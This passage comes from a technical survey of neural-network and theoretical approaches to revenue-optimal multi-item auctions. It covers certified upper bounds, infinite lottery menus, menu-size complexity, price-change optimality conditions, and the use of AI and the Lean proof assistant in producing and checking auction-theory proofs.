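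Training uses sampled reports to adjust the network and lower the bound, and it needs no penalty term. This is an advantage over the dual networks that Hashimoto and colleagues trained for one buyer, which satisfied their constraints only approximately.

### Lifting the bound to continuous values

With several items, rounding values up can lower revenue, so a bound for the grid may not hold for the original problem. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues solve this with a step called lifting, which extends the flow from the grid points to all the values between them.

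Suppose the grid flow goes from 1 to 0.75. The lifted flow then goes from 0.97 to 0.72, from 0.9 to 0.65, and so on, always between values the same distance below their grid points. Because the density is uniform, the amounts still balance. The two values still differ by 0.25, so the subtracted term in the virtual value does not change, and the virtual value at 0.72 is 0.03 lower than at 0.75. Every virtual value is at or below that of its grid point, so lifting cannot raise the bound.

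In the four-value example, the bound falls from 0.375 to 0.3125, and the true optimum is 0.25. With 50 grid values, the bound falls from 0.26 to 0.255. Lifting works for any valid flow, so even a poorly trained network yields a true bound for continuous values.

With other distributions, the density may vary differently in each cell, and copying the flow this way would leave it unbalanced. The paper instead spreads the flow over each cell in proportion to the density. This keeps the flow balanced, but the sending types' values can average up to one grid step below their grid points, in which case too little is subtracted from the virtual values. The bound therefore needs a correction equal to the number of items times the grid spacing times the average ratio of a type's incoming flow to its probability. With several bidders, the average uses the largest of their ratios.

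This correction can be very large. In the trained four-value chain, the ratios are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the correction would be 0.375, doubling the bound to 0.75, which is more than the buyer's average value. Refining the grid doesn't help if flow still moves down one grid point at a time, because the flow then takes more steps. With 50 values, the correction would be 0.49. Jiang and colleagues prove that the correction vanishes as the grid is refined if the minimum share sent to the sink stays fixed, because a fixed minimum limits how long flow can circulate. Their final minimum is only five in a million, so the proof guarantees a small correction only on an extremely fine grid.

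### How wide the ranges are

The table gives their results for values uniform on [0,1]. The gap is the difference between the certified bound and the revenue of the best truthful auction, as a percentage of the bound.

| Bidders, items | Items sold separately | Best truthful auction | Certified upper bound | Gap | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.500 | 0.549 (exact optimum) | 0.552 | under 0.6% | – |
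| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.876 (GemNet) | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 |
| 3, 2 | 1.063 | 1.079 (GemNet) | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 |

With two bidders, the range is narrow enough to be informative. GemNet earns 0.043 more than selling the items separately, and at most another 0.016 is possible. With three bidders, GemNet gains only 0.016 over separate sales and up to 0.041 more might be possible, so we can't tell from the certificate whether GemNet has found most of the benefit of selling the items together.

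Each gap is probably due in part to the bound being too high. In the one-buyer problem, a grid with 50 values per item gave a bound of 0.558, which is 1.6% above the known optimum, and reaching 0.552 required 200 values per item. The bound for two bidders also uses 50 values per item. If its error is similar, GemNet's revenue is less than 1.8% below the optimum.

With two bidders, RegretNet earns 0.908 with a measured regret of only about 0.001. That revenue is above the certified bound, so no DSIC auction can earn as much. This conclusion depends on lifting, because the bound on the grid before lifting was also 0.908. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is below the bound, so the comparison does not show whether a DSIC auction could match it.

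Yao's problems allow a more precise test because their values are discrete and the optimum is known. In all seven cases, with between two and eight bidders, the upper bound equals the optimal revenue to four decimal places. GemNet's revenue matches the optimum in six cases and falls short by 0.001 in the other. RegretNet's revenue exceeds the optimum in six of the seven.

For two bidders with uniform values, exact linear programs could also be solved with up to ten grid values per item but became intractable at twelve. The network's bounds on the grid were within about 0.2% of the exact answers. Training the networks took between a few seconds, for Yao's problems, and five to ten hours, for the largest case.

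Jiang and colleagues also tried the Beta(1,2) distribution, under which low values are more likely. They report upper bounds of 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, compared with GemNet's revenue of 0.558 and 0.733. These bounds leave out the correction, so they apply only to the grid version of the problem and do not certify a revenue range for continuous values.

### Revenue is pinned down, the auction is not

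The 1.8% gap means that GemNet provably earns at least 98.2% of what any DSIC auction could earn with two bidders and two uniform items, including auctions that use lotteries or favour one bidder. That may be enough for a seller, but it isn't enough for a theorist, because very different auctions can earn revenue within this range.

Okada and Mikami cite a revenue of 0.871 from a simple family of auctions that combine bundle sales, single-item sales and reserve prices, only 0.6% below the revenue of GemNet, whose menus come from networks and have no known formula. AMenuNet, a network restricted to a narrower class of truthful auctions, earns 0.863 with a different allocation. In one slice that Wang and colleagues plot, AMenuNet gives a bidder nothing over a large region where GemNet sells them an item. GemNet's plots resemble the optimal menu for one buyer, which may help someone form a conjecture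 about the optimum for values uniform on [0,1], which is still unknown.

The optimum is known when the seller must always sell both items. Okada and Mikami prove that, for values uniform on [c, c + 1] with any c, the best auction under this condition uses the same allocation rule as their auction for large c, but without the reserve price. At c = 0 it earns 637/810, or about 0.786. Their proof also constructs virtual values, but as exact formulas, and they checked the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The candidate auction came from a 2007 study of a small family of auctions, which did not use a neural network.

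Their theorem for sellers who may keep the items shows that an auction can earn almost the optimal revenue without having the optimal form. At c = 10, the optimal auction has a reserve price of about 20.05 for the bundle. Removing the reserve lowers expected revenue by about 0.00001 out of 20.79, or one part in two million. The resulting auction always sells both items and is not optimal, but ruling it out numerically would require a revenue range thousands of times narrower than those in the table.

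## What numerical search cannot establish

With one buyer, a network with enough offers can come arbitrarily close to the optimal revenue. But a close approximation is not enough to prove a theorem, and some optimal mechanisms require infinitely many offers.

### An optimum with infinitely many lotteries

Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with one additive buyer and two items. The values are independent, each with density 2(1 − x) on [0,1], so low values are more likely than high ones. Their procedure of moving down from the top edge of the square until the weight passed sums to zero stopped at 2/3 in every column for uniform values. Here the stopping point depends on x, the buyer's value for the first item:

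s(x) = (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x).

For x below about 0.062, this curve separates the buyers who get nothing from those who get the second item. A buyer above the curve gains their value for the second item minus s(x). The slope of this gain in x is 2/(4 − 5x)², which by Rochet's lemma is the buyer's chance of also getting the first item. The curve bends everywhere, so the chance is different at every x, and each x needs its own lottery:

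| Value of the first item | Chance of getting it along with the second | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.5000 |
| 0.03 | 13.5% | 0.5002 |
| 0.06 | 14.6% | 0.5007 |
| above 0.062 | 100% | 0.5535 |

The same offers exist with the items swapped, and about 3% of buyers take a lottery from each set. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that every optimal mechanism gives buyers the same utility as this one, so no finite menu is optimal.

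A trained network would probably make the menu look much simpler than it is. In a plot, the lottery buyers would form a strip 0.06 wide that appears to be a single shade, as if they all bought the same lottery with odds of about 13.5%. The region where nobody buys would look like a pentagon, because its curved sides differ from straight lines by less than 0.0002.

The optimal menu earns about 0.3311, and replacing all the lotteries on each side with the single best one lowers revenue by less than a billionth. Even a test with a billion buyers could not detect this difference, because its standard error would be about 0.00001. A theorist who deleted every offer that seemed to add no revenue, which is usually a sensible check, would keep only one lottery on each side and wrongly conjecture that this menu is optimal.

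### How close finite menus come

The loss is so small because it depends on the square of the gap between the curve and the straight lines that replace it, and each gap shrinks with the square of the line's length. Doubling the number of lotteries therefore divides the loss by about 16. *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (Gonczarowski, 2017) uses this geometry to prove that, in the same example, a menu needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/4) offers to come within ε of the optimal revenue.

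For an upper bound, Gonczarowski cites Hart and Nisan's result that on the order of 1/ε⁴ offers are always enough for two items with values between 0 and 1. Gonczarowski lowers this to 1/ε² for densities that satisfy 3f + x·∇f ≥ 0, a common assumption in economics. Under this condition, some optimal menu has no offer that makes both items uncertain, so rounding the prices is enough. The example violates the condition at high values, but its optimal menu has the required form, so the better bound still applies.

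Values without an upper limit are harder to handle. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, prove that if an additive buyer's values are independent, finite menus can still earn any share of the optimal revenue below 100%. But when values are correlated, there are distributions for two items under which no finite menu guarantees any fixed share of the optimum, according to *Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (2020). A network's revenue there would be almost no evidence of what the best mechanism earns. The same paper shows that the problem disappears if the buyer can buy several offers from the menu, which stops the seller from charging more for a package than for its parts.

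### Menus that grow with the number of items

A finite menu may still be too long to train. In the earlier example from Ma and colleagues, a buyer values each of m goods at 0 or 1. The optimal rule is to charge 1 for each good, but a menu needs 2^m offers to express it.

The TEDI network computes a price f(a) for any allocation a and keeps f convex, which loses no revenue. If an allocation cost more than the average price of two others that average to it, every buyer would prefer one of those two. After the first layer, the network only adds numbers with nonnegative weights and takes the largest number in each group, and both operations preserve convexity. Because f is convex, any local maximum of the buyer's gain, a·x − f(a), is also a global maximum, so standard software can find the best allocation.

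TEDI blurs the buyer's choice without a softmax by keeping two trial allocations for each simulated buyer during training. After every price update, it moves them towards higher gains with some random noise, so that good allocations come up more often. It accounts for lost sales by combining the difference in revenue between the two allocations with the effect of a price change on the choice between them.

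The table compares TEDI with networks that use lists. In the three-buyer problems, the seller pays 1 to produce a good and nothing to copy it, so buyers never compete for the same unit.

| Problem | List of offers | TEDI | Better of item and bundle pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer, 10 goods worth 0 or 1 | 4.06 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| 1 buyer, 10 uniform goods | 3.447 | 3.462 | 3.448 |
| 3 buyers, 2 uniform goods | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.260 |
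| 3 buyers, 10 uniform goods | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 3 buyers, 30 uniform goods | 5.20 | 5.88 | 5.33 |

The list does better with two goods and worse with ten or more. With thirty, it earns less than a single price for the whole bundle. But TEDI does not find the optimum either. In the first problem, it earns less than the one-sentence rule. In the second, it earns less than the Straight-Jacket Auction's 3.478, which RochetNet almost matched in a much longer run that treated all items alike. Ma and colleagues note that TEDI can't be applied directly to auctions in which bidders compete for single units.

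Counting offers can make a simple rule look complicated. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the buyer can choose from 1,024 offers by answering ten yes-or-no questions. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) proposes counting only basic offers, which the buyer can combine by adding their prices. *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019) counts offers that differ only in how the items are labelled as one offer. The rule for ten goods has complexity 10 by either count. The 2019 paper proves that for a unit-demand buyer with independent values, the size of near-optimal menus, by its count, grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the number of items.

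Short menus can also earn most of the revenue. In the example with values of 0 or 1, the best bundle price earns 66% of the optimum with ten goods, 80% with a hundred and 92% with a thousand. Babaioff and colleagues prove that menus of polynomial size can come within any fixed percentage of the revenue from item pricing. Combined with Giannakopoulos and Hahn's factor of 2.5, this result guarantees almost 40% of the optimal revenue for an additive buyer with independent values. But for some distributions, a menu needs exponentially many offers to come within a fraction 1/n of the optimum.

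### What a set of test cases leaves open

A result that holds for two items may fail for three. Suppose an additive buyer's values are uniform on [0.1, 1.1]. With two items, selling only the bundle is optimal. With three, selling only the bundle earns at most 1.091, at a price of about 1.38. Also offering each item alone for 0.90 raises revenue to 1.094. A run with three items would probably detect this, but no number of runs can cover every number of items. In the Straight-Jacket Auction, for example, bundle sizes start to drop out only at five items.

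Numerical search can show that a mechanism is not optimal by finding one better truthful menu, but it can't show exactly where the mechanism stops being optimal. For example, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a common price for two items stops being optimal above c = 1. Adding the best lottery that tosses a coin between the items raises revenue by about 0.00005 at c = 1.1 and by only 0.00000004 at c = 1.01. Runs of any fixed precision would therefore miss the change over some range of c above 1.

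A training run also can't show that its menu is the only optimal one. Suppose a buyer values one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller can offer the item with probability q for a price of q, or for certain at a price of 2 − q. The low-value buyer takes the lottery and the high-value buyer takes the item, so revenue is

½q + ½(2 − q) = 1,

which is optimal for every q between 0 and 1. Ten runs could end with ten different menus, or all ten could happen to agree. Proving uniqueness takes a dual solution. In the infinite-menu example, Daskalakis and colleagues use the fact that every optimal mechanism must satisfy complementary slackness with the same optimal transport plan, which leaves only one possible utility function.

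### Selection towards simple answers

The mechanisms that networks have suggested and people have then proved optimal are all very simple, with at most two different prices on each menu. Producing a theorem requires someone to recognise a rule in the network's output and then prove it optimal, and both are easier when the menu is short. Researchers also rarely publish runs that gave them no conjecture, so readers cannot tell from the published theorems how often the method fails.

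The tests on known problems have a similar bias. Dütting and colleagues say RochetNet closely matches the proved optima because those optima have finite menus. They also used the network to test a conjecture that, for two independent uniform values, the buyers who gain nothing always form a pentagon. The plots agreed, though in some the pentagon had lost one or more sides. This is weak evidence about the exact shape, because the region in the infinite-menu example would also look like a pentagon when plotted.

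A long menu can have a short description. The infinite menu follows from the formula for s(x) and one bundle price. Daskalakis and colleagues note that every known optimal mechanism for independent values has a similar description. In each, a buyer's gain is their distance from the region where nobody buys, measured by adding up the differences in each value. A theorist could therefore try to find a formula for that region's border instead of reading the offers one by one. None of the proved cases was found this way, so it is unclear how well it would work with a network's approximate output.

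### Assumptions that a proof inherits

A proof removes the doubts about numerical error and untested cases, but it shows that a mechanism is optimal only for the distribution of values in the model, which the theorems assume the seller knows. For a unit-demand buyer and two items with values uniform on [0, 1], the optimal common price is 0.577. If the values are actually uniform on [0, 0.8], this price earns 0.277, about 10% less than the 0.308 that the best price would earn. If no value exceeds 0.577, nothing sells. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists robustness to such changes among the unsolved problems for learned mechanisms.

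Some of the theorems also assume that the values are independent. Suppose each item's value is still uniform on [0,1], but the two values always add up to 1. The best common price for a unit-demand buyer is then 0.5, which everyone pays. The seller can earn more by offering a coin toss between the items for 0.5, which is exactly its worth to every buyer, and either item for certain at 0.75. Half the buyers take the coin toss and half buy an item for certain, so revenue rises to 0.625. Duality itself does not require independence. The proved triangle examples, for instance, have dependent values.

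Finally, the theorems assume that buyers are risk-neutral, so a 50% chance of an item is worth half as much to them as the item. In the first lottery example, the full bundle costs 4 more than the option with a 50% chance of the first item, so risk-neutral buyers choose the bundle if they value that item above 8. If buyers instead treat the 50% chance as worth only 40% of the item, they switch to the bundle at 6.67, and the proof that these prices are optimal no longer applies. A single common price earns the same from risk-averse buyers as from risk-neutral ones because it involves no lottery. But a menu with lotteries might earn more from risk-averse buyers, so the common price would also need a new proof of optimality.

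## Whether automated methods help economic theorists

Hashimoto and colleagues present their unit-demand theorems as an example of AI taking over part of a theorist's work. They think few economists know or appreciate automated mechanism design, and argue that it can supply the conjecture and hints about the dual solution. They concede that, with hindsight, someone might have found such a simple mechanism without a computer, but say that deriving it from first principles alone would have been "nearly infeasible".

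### What the computer contributed

The computer did little of the work. Its plots suggested a common price and the rough shape of the dual functions. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the cases, worked out the formulas, extended them to n items and other distributions, and wrote the proofs. For the threshold theorem, the runs produced only a common price at c = 0 and c = 1, and they found the threshold and the transport plan themselves.

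"Nearly infeasible" is probably too strong, since the earlier argument about a seller who knows the ratios between the buyer's values proves the power-family theorem in a few lines. Still, a short proof is much easier to find once you know what to prove. It isn't obvious that items with exponents 1/2 and 2 should have the same price, and the training run gave a reason to look for a proof.

Some researchers train these networks to study the learned mechanism itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* surveys this approach, in which researchers test the mechanism instead of replacing it with a formula.

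### The two-item optimum from price changes

Theorists have also made progress without networks. Chen and Gui extend the textbook analysis of a monopolist's price to several items, starting from the fact that no small price change can raise revenue at the optimum. This gives two conditions:

- If some buyers choose an offer, a small change in its price must leave revenue unchanged to first order.
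- If nobody chooses an offer, a small cut in its price must not raise revenue.

The conditions cover every possible lottery, because leaving an offer off the menu is equivalent to pricing it just high enough that no one buys it. They also cover groups of offers whose prices change together. The earlier calculation that gave the price of 2/3 considered only menus without lotteries.

Suppose two items have values uniform on [0,1]. By a known lemma, an optimal menu gives buyers who value the second item at least as much as the first, if they buy anything, the second item for certain and the first with some probability q. For each value x₁ of the first item, let t be the lowest value of the second at which these buyers buy. As x₁ rises, t falls at rate q, and q never decreases.

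Raising a price takes utility away from the buyers who pay it, so the transformed measure gives the effect on revenue. At a given x₁, these buyers have a weight of 1 on the top edge and −3(1 − t) below it. A price rise therefore changes revenue at the rate 3(1 − t) − 1, or

2 − 3t.

Where t is less than x₁, x₁ replaces it in the formula. Raising the price helps where t is below 2/3, and cutting it helps where t is above 2/3. The menu follows in four steps:

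1. Some buyers must take both items. For those who value both at almost 1, the rate is about −1, so if nobody bought the bundle, cutting its price until they did would raise revenue.
2. No lottery can sell. If one did, its gains and losses would have to cancel, which is possible only if t is above 2/3 at the lowest x₁ among its buyers. At every lower x₁, t would then be above 2/3 too, and a price cut there would raise revenue. If the lottery's buyers already started at x₁ = 0, cutting the price of the second item alone would attract some of them and raise revenue. A continuous range of lotteries fails as well, because t would have to stay at exactly 2/3 while q made it fall.
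3. Buyers with low x₁ therefore take the second item alone, and the first condition sets its price at 2/3.
4. Let a be the value of x₁ at which buyers switch to the bundle. When the bundle's price rises, the gains are proportional to 3(2/3 − a)²/4 and the losses to 1/6. They are equal at a = (2 − √2)/3, or about 0.195, so the bundle costs 2/3 + a, or about 0.862.

Some symmetric menu must be optimal, and only one meets both conditions, so that one is optimal. The proof does not require a candidate or a transport plan.

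### New two-item cases

For other distributions, Chen and Gui replace 2/3 with a curve ζ, the value of t at which the rate is zero for each x₁. When the two values are independent with the same density g and distribution function G, the curve satisfies

ζg(ζ)/(1 − G(ζ)) = 2 + x₁g′(x₁)/g(x₁).

The shape of ζ largely determines the menu. If ζ never falls and crosses the diagonal once, the menu has no lotteries. If ζ is convex, the seller needs at most the bundle and two mirror-image offers, which may be lotteries. If ζ is concave, the menu may need infinitely many lotteries. These results also hold for correlated values, as long as the density is symmetric and meets a regularity condition that rules out steep falls.

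The convex case was new, and it includes truncated Pareto distributions. For example, suppose each value has density 2/(1 + x)² on [0,1]. The equation gives

ζ = [√((1 + x₁)² + 4) − (1 + x₁)]/2,

which falls from 0.618 to 0.414 and is convex. Solving for the remaining numbers gives a price of about 0.665 for both items, or 0.618 for either item plus a 27% chance of the other. About 3% of buyers choose each lottery. Replacing the lotteries with single items would lower revenue by less than 0.00001, so a training run would probably miss them.

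Truncated normal distributions, whose curve is concave, were also new. If the curve peaks at x₁ = 0, the optimal menu is infinite. If it peaks later, Chen and Gui's simulations suggest that the menu has no lotteries, but Chen and Gui do not prove this.

### The threshold for a unit-demand buyer

Chen and Gui apply the same conditions to items that are substitutes. For a unit-demand buyer and two items with values uniform on [0,1], they recover Pavlov's result that the seller should offer only single items. They also show that selling the items separately, without lotteries, stops being optimal once the lowest possible value is high enough. This holds for any number of items with independent, identically distributed values whose density never rises. It complements the theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues, which gives the exact threshold but only for uniform values.

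For uniform values on [c, c + 1], a price-change argument gives the same threshold. Start with the best common price p for n items and add a lottery that gives each item with probability 1/n, priced just below p. It attracts only buyers whose values are all nearly equal, so they form a thin column along the diagonal of the cube. Per unit of the column's cross-section, they have a weight of c + 1 on the upper faces and −(n + 1)(c + 1 − p) inside. The lottery leaves them slightly better off, which raises revenue if their total weight is positive. So a common price is not optimal if

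(n + 1)(c + 1 − p) < c + 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it fails under exactly this condition. With two items and c = 2, for example, p is about 2.215, so the left-hand side is 2.35 and the right-hand side is 3.

Half of the threshold theorem has a one-paragraph proof that also produces a better menu. The other half states that a common price is optimal up to the threshold. Proving it requires ruling out every other menu, which Hashimoto and colleagues do with their transport plan.

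### Where each approach works better

With two symmetric items, theorists learn more from studying price changes than from training neural networks. Studying price changes gives them the menu directly, covers whole families of distributions, and can find even lotteries that add almost nothing to revenue.

With more items, Chen and Gui's conditions usually reveal only part of the menu. For instance, some buyers must take the full bundle if items are worth more together than separately, and every single item must sell if they are worth less together. Such facts can rule out a proposed menu but do not determine the prices of all the other offers. By contrast, Hashimoto and colleagues used networks and duality to find complete optima for any number of items, though only for very simple menus.

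Theorists can also combine the two approaches. They could use a network to find a candidate menu for three items, then use the price conditions to test it against lotteries that the network missed.

### Theorems from solved small cases

Computer scientists were deriving general theorems from small optimisation problems well before they used neural networks to do it. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer did so for redistributing auction payments, in work published in 2009. Suppose a group owns one item and wants it to go to the member who values it most. A second-price auction achieves this, but the winner's payment leaves the group. The group can return some of the money without giving anyone a reason to lie, as long as nobody's rebate depends on their own bid.

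For a fixed number of bidders, a linear program can find the linear rebate rule that guarantees the largest share of the payment is returned to them. With four bidders, each receives 2/7 of the second-highest of the other three bids, minus 1/7 of the lowest. The rebates always add up to between 4/7 of the payment and all of it. Guo and Conitzer solved the program for every number of bidders n. The guaranteed share is 1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is over 98% for ten bidders. Small linear programs like these have exact fractions as solutions, so patterns are easier to recognise in them than in a trained network's approximate prices.

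In a recent proof, Giannakopoulos and Hahn also begin with a discrete problem. They consider an additive buyer whose values for two items are drawn independently from the same distribution on the grid 0, 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. For every K, they construct dual certificates that give the largest possible ratio of optimal revenue to the revenue from selling the items separately. As K grows, this ratio approaches about 1.2785, so selling two such items separately always earns at least 78% of the optimum. Hart and Nisan had shown only that this largest ratio lies between 1.278 and 1.368.

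The closest parallel to the work of Hashimoto and colleagues is *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), which studies trade between one seller and one buyer who each have a private value for an item. The mechanism picks one of them at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the paper constructs examples in which it performs badly. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search for such examples numerically and infer formulas from them. They themselves identified the recurring pattern in the formulas, and GPT helped them develop the proofs. AI thus helped at every stage, including the guesswork and the proof, which Hashimoto and colleagues did themselves. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) had already applied AI-guided evolutionary search to the same mechanism.

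### AI-written proofs

Hashimoto and colleagues call their results "rigorously verified", meaning that they wrote a proof. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs in auction theory too. One example concerns the bound, mentioned earlier, on how much more any mechanism can earn from an additive buyer than the better of item pricing and bundle pricing. The best known factor had been 5.2 since 2015, and three groups improved it in autumn 2026, each using AI differently.

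Researchers at Google used Cogentic, a system of AI agents, which derived a factor of 3.52 autonomously. *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026) gives a factor of about 2.645. Its author had the first idea, which applied to a class of regular distributions. AI generalised it and then developed the refinement that led to the bound. Giannakopoulos and Hahn, who have the best factor, 2.5, say the main ideas are their own. They used AI to explore, to check arguments and to tune the numerical parameters in three technical steps.

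| Work | Factor | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Google researchers | 3.52 | derived the result autonomously |
| *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* | 2.645 | generalised and refined the author's idea |
| Giannakopoulos and Hahn | 2.5 | helped explore, check and tune the proof |

People supplied the main ideas for the best bound, but they also learned from the AI's proof. Giannakopoulos and Hahn already had a factor of 3.5 when the Google result appeared. They say the Google proof's use of tail probabilities (the chances that values exceed a given level) became a starting point for many of their arguments. They left out slightly better bounds that AI had suggested, because the arguments were more obscure and added no insight. So even a correct proof may be of limited use to theorists if it doesn't explain much.

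In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Song Zuo and David Woodruff describe using Gemini for a smaller task. An earlier paper had proved a version of the revelation principle only for bids that are rational numbers. Gemini extended the result to all real bids, generalised a second theorem without being asked, and wrote the technical section with human suggestions and minor corrections.

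### Machine-checked proofs

People can overlook errors in a written proof, whoever wrote it. The 2018 paper on the Straight-Jacket Auction contains a reversed inequality, and Shen, Tang and Zuo's introductions have a wrong sign in a price. In Hashimoto and colleagues' main text, the formula for the pushed measure uses the buyer's highest value instead of the lowest. The highest value is always c + 1 on the relevant face, so the printed formula would make the density constant. None of these errors seems to undermine the main theorems, but finding them takes careful reading.

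A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a proof. The idea of using one in auction theory dates back to at least 2013, when *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* set out to build a toolbox of machine-checked basic results for auction designers to use. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) found that such work was still less sophisticated in auction theory than in the theory of voting and collective choice.

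Language models have since made it much cheaper to translate papers into Lean. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library that by July 2026 contained 20 fully translated papers and four partly translated ones, with nearly a million lines of code. Translating one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Garg found no fatal errors in the papers, but did find unstated assumptions and incorrect proofs of some true theorems, for which the AI found new proofs. The library covers several kinds of auction, but not revenue-maximising sales of several items.

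No theorem that began with a network's output appears to have a machine-checked proof. Okada and Mikami's theorem on two bidders, which was found without a network, seems to be the only result on optimal multi-item auctions that has one.

The dual proof for the power family looks like a good place to start, because it is mainly an explicit formula and a few inequalities. But it uses integration by parts and functions that are differentiable only almost everywhere, and Garg notes that Lean is better suited to discrete arguments. Two papers that relied on continuous probability each took over 100,000 lines.

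Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If the library defined "convex" or "truthful" incorrectly, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Garg considers translating statements into Lean the main bottleneck. People have checked few of the library's statements against the original papers. The library relies on a language model to judge the rest, and that model could repeat the mistakes of the one that wrote the code.
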